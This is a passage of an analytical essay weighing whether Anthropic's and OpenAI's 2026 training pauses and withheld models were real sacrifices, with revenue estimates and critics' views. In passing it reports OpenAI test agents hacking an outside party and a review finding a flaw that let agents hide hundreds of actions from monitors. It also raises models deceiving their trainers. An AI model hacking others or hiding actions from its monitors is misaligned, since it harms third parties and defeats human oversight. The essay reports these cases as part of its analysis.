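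The wait therefore delays research by much less than 14 days. Suppose Anthropic's researchers work twice as fast with the old model as they would without AI, and 2.5 times as fast with the new one. In 14 days, they would complete 28 days' worth of unaided work with the old model, compared with 35 with the new one. Once they had the new model, they would make up the 7-day difference in 2.8 days. These speeds are invented, but the delay would reach 14 days only if research stopped completely during the wait.

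Häggström criticises the offer. He supposes that, once AI systems begin improving themselves, six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach the level he fears. Six waits of up to 14 days would total at most 84 days, or about 17 days in the example above. He had earlier compared Amodei's proposals to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving towards a canyon in thick fog, but he now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

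The third step was a much larger sacrifice. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the essay also disclosed the postponement of Anthropic's next large training run by at least six weeks. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. Six weeks is longer than the Astra-related hold at OpenAI can have lasted, and long enough for the lead among the top labs to change.

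Rivals had not agreed to match any of this. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared restraint among labs rather than a delay by OpenAI alone. It called for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and for labs to prove their safeguards at each new threshold. It left open where the first threshold should be and how a lab would pass it.

Anthropic took these steps voluntarily and can still end them. The six-week minimum isn't tied to any safety result, so the company could resume on schedule without having solved any safety problems. As of early December, it was unclear whether Anthropic would wait longer if its safety work fell behind.

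### Has Anthropic given up revenue or its lead?

Several decisions are relevant to Amodei's claim that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, but most were not about training.

| Decision | What Anthropic gave up | Other reasons for it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the first Claude private in 2022 | Possibly the lead in consumer AI | The product may not have been ready |
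| Ending sales to Chinese-controlled companies in 2025 | Several hundred million dollars, according to Amodei | It made copying by competitors harder |
| Limiting Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 | Sales of its strongest model to everyone else | An attack using the model would have hurt the company |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms in 2026 | A contract worth up to $200 million, and other government business | It pleased many staff and customers |
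| Postponing its next large run in November 2026 | At least six weeks of training | It strengthened the case for the laws Amodei wants |

Giving up sales to Chinese-controlled companies is the clearest example of lost revenue. If "several hundred million" means $300 million, that was about 6% of the roughly $5 billion a year that Anthropic was earning in the summer of 2025. A company seeking only short-term profit would probably not have given that up. The Pentagon refusal cost Anthropic less in direct sales but exposed the company to a penalty it could not predict.

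The claim about Anthropic's lead has weaker support. In 2022, the company had a private model and no customers, so it gave up a chance of leading rather than an existing lead. Mythos Preview is a better example because rivals could catch up while Anthropic restricted sales of the model. But Anthropic could still use it for its own research, which may matter more than sales in a race to build the next model.

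Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits Anthropic with bold stands at substantial cost but calls some of its other conduct deeply disappointing. In his reply to the November essay, he adds that circumstances sometimes force the company into the right or wrong choice in ways that outsiders do not see. His description of the record is fair. Amodei can point to real sacrifices, but a list of them does not show how often the company faced the same choice and chose revenue. The narrower security standard of May 2025 and the withdrawn promise to pause should be counted alongside those sacrifices.

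Anthropic has grown very quickly despite these sacrifices, and it can reasonably say that principle and growth have gone together. But because of that growth, it has not had to choose between its principles and its survival.

### Incidents, money and self-judgement

A common objection is that the labs in these cases held back only after public embarrassment. This fits OpenAI's July pause well, because the company had private warnings from May onwards but kept its tests running until its agents had hacked somebody else. The objection fits the Astra finding less well, because that came from OpenAI's own tests of a model that had done no harm, and it does not fit the 2022 Claude decision at all.

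Even if an incident prompts a pause, the restraint may be real. People often take a danger seriously only after seeing it, and Altman said that the Hugging Face incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The greater worry is that if a lab needs an accident before it will slow down, its restraint can't protect against a first accident too large to recover from.

The pauses were also short. They lasted two weeks, at most 39 days, and six weeks, whereas biologists held back from recombinant DNA experiments for seven months. A pause of a few weeks can be enough to rebuild a computing environment, but it is unlikely to be enough to solve a research problem such as how to tell whether a model is deceiving its trainers. OpenAI had asked for evidence on that kind of question.

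The labs judged their own cases. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework while its largest run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that it wanted to build on the framework and go beyond it, and its stricter monitoring supports this. But a lab that can rewrite its rules during a pause could also loosen them.

In October, METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system. They had carried out the review earlier in the year and found several new vulnerabilities, one of which would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it relies on in production, but as BNN Bloomberg notes, the reviewers had not verified this. Independent reviewers can find problems that a lab has missed, but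 nobody outside OpenAI decided when it was safe to resume training.

The last objection is that only companies with money and a lead can make such gestures. It applies most strongly to Anthropic's November steps. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Amodei announced the delay to the run 11 days later, when the company had just raised a record sum. Delaying the run before the listing would have been a harder test, because investors could have responded by paying less for the shares.

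This objection does not fit OpenAI well. When it shelved GPT-6.1, the company had plenty of cash from investors, but it was making heavy losses, its revenue had stopped growing, and at least one rival model was ahead of its own. That is the kind of pressure that is supposed to weaken a lab's restraint.

Axios reported that OpenAI slowed Astra down as its own framework required. That is better than rewriting such promises before having to keep them, as labs have tended to do. But the framework did not require OpenAI to pause RL on every model it meant to release, so it explains only part of what the company did.

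### Lost sales and lost ground

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought great cost and delays, and in November it described its pause in training and testing as a competitive cost. It did not put an amount of money on either. The drop in the number of chips used for Astra-class models is stronger evidence that research slowed, but many of those chips went to other work, and the drop does not show that OpenAI lost sales.

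Withholding GPT-6.1 could have cost OpenAI up to roughly $770 million, assuming, as before, that a new model adds 10% to revenue. On that assumption, each week of delay costs about $96 million, and GPT-6.2 arrived at most about eight weeks after GPT-6.1 could have gone on sale. The total is less than 6% of the company's $13.5 billion operating loss in the latest quarter. The cost was lower if GPT-6.1 would have added less than 10% to revenue, or if customers waited for GPT-6.2.

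OpenAI's revenue was flat in October and November, when GPT-6.1 would have been on sale. Revenue of $50 billion a year was a fifth below the roughly $62.5 billion the company had hoped for. A 10% boost from GPT-6.1 would have added $5 billion, or two-fifths of the gap, so shelving the model would not fully explain the shortfall. Stronger rivals and ordinary changes in demand could account for the rest, or for all of it.

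The effect on OpenAI's position is even harder to measure, because nobody can compare the models OpenAI released with the ones it would have had if training had never stopped. Published scores cover only released models, and a pause in RL during August might weaken a model that comes out months later. GPT-6 Astra scored the same as two rival models in October, so the summer's delays did not push OpenAI out of the leading group, though it might have ranked first without them.

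The same problem applies to Anthropic, whose accounts record the sales it made but not the ones it turned down. Its growth after 2022 does not show how large it would have become if it had released Claude before ChatGPT came out. The six-week postponement will be easier to study because Anthropic announced it in advance and competitors' release dates are public. If another lab takes a clear lead in the first half of 2027, Anthropic's decision about its next training run will be more expensive.
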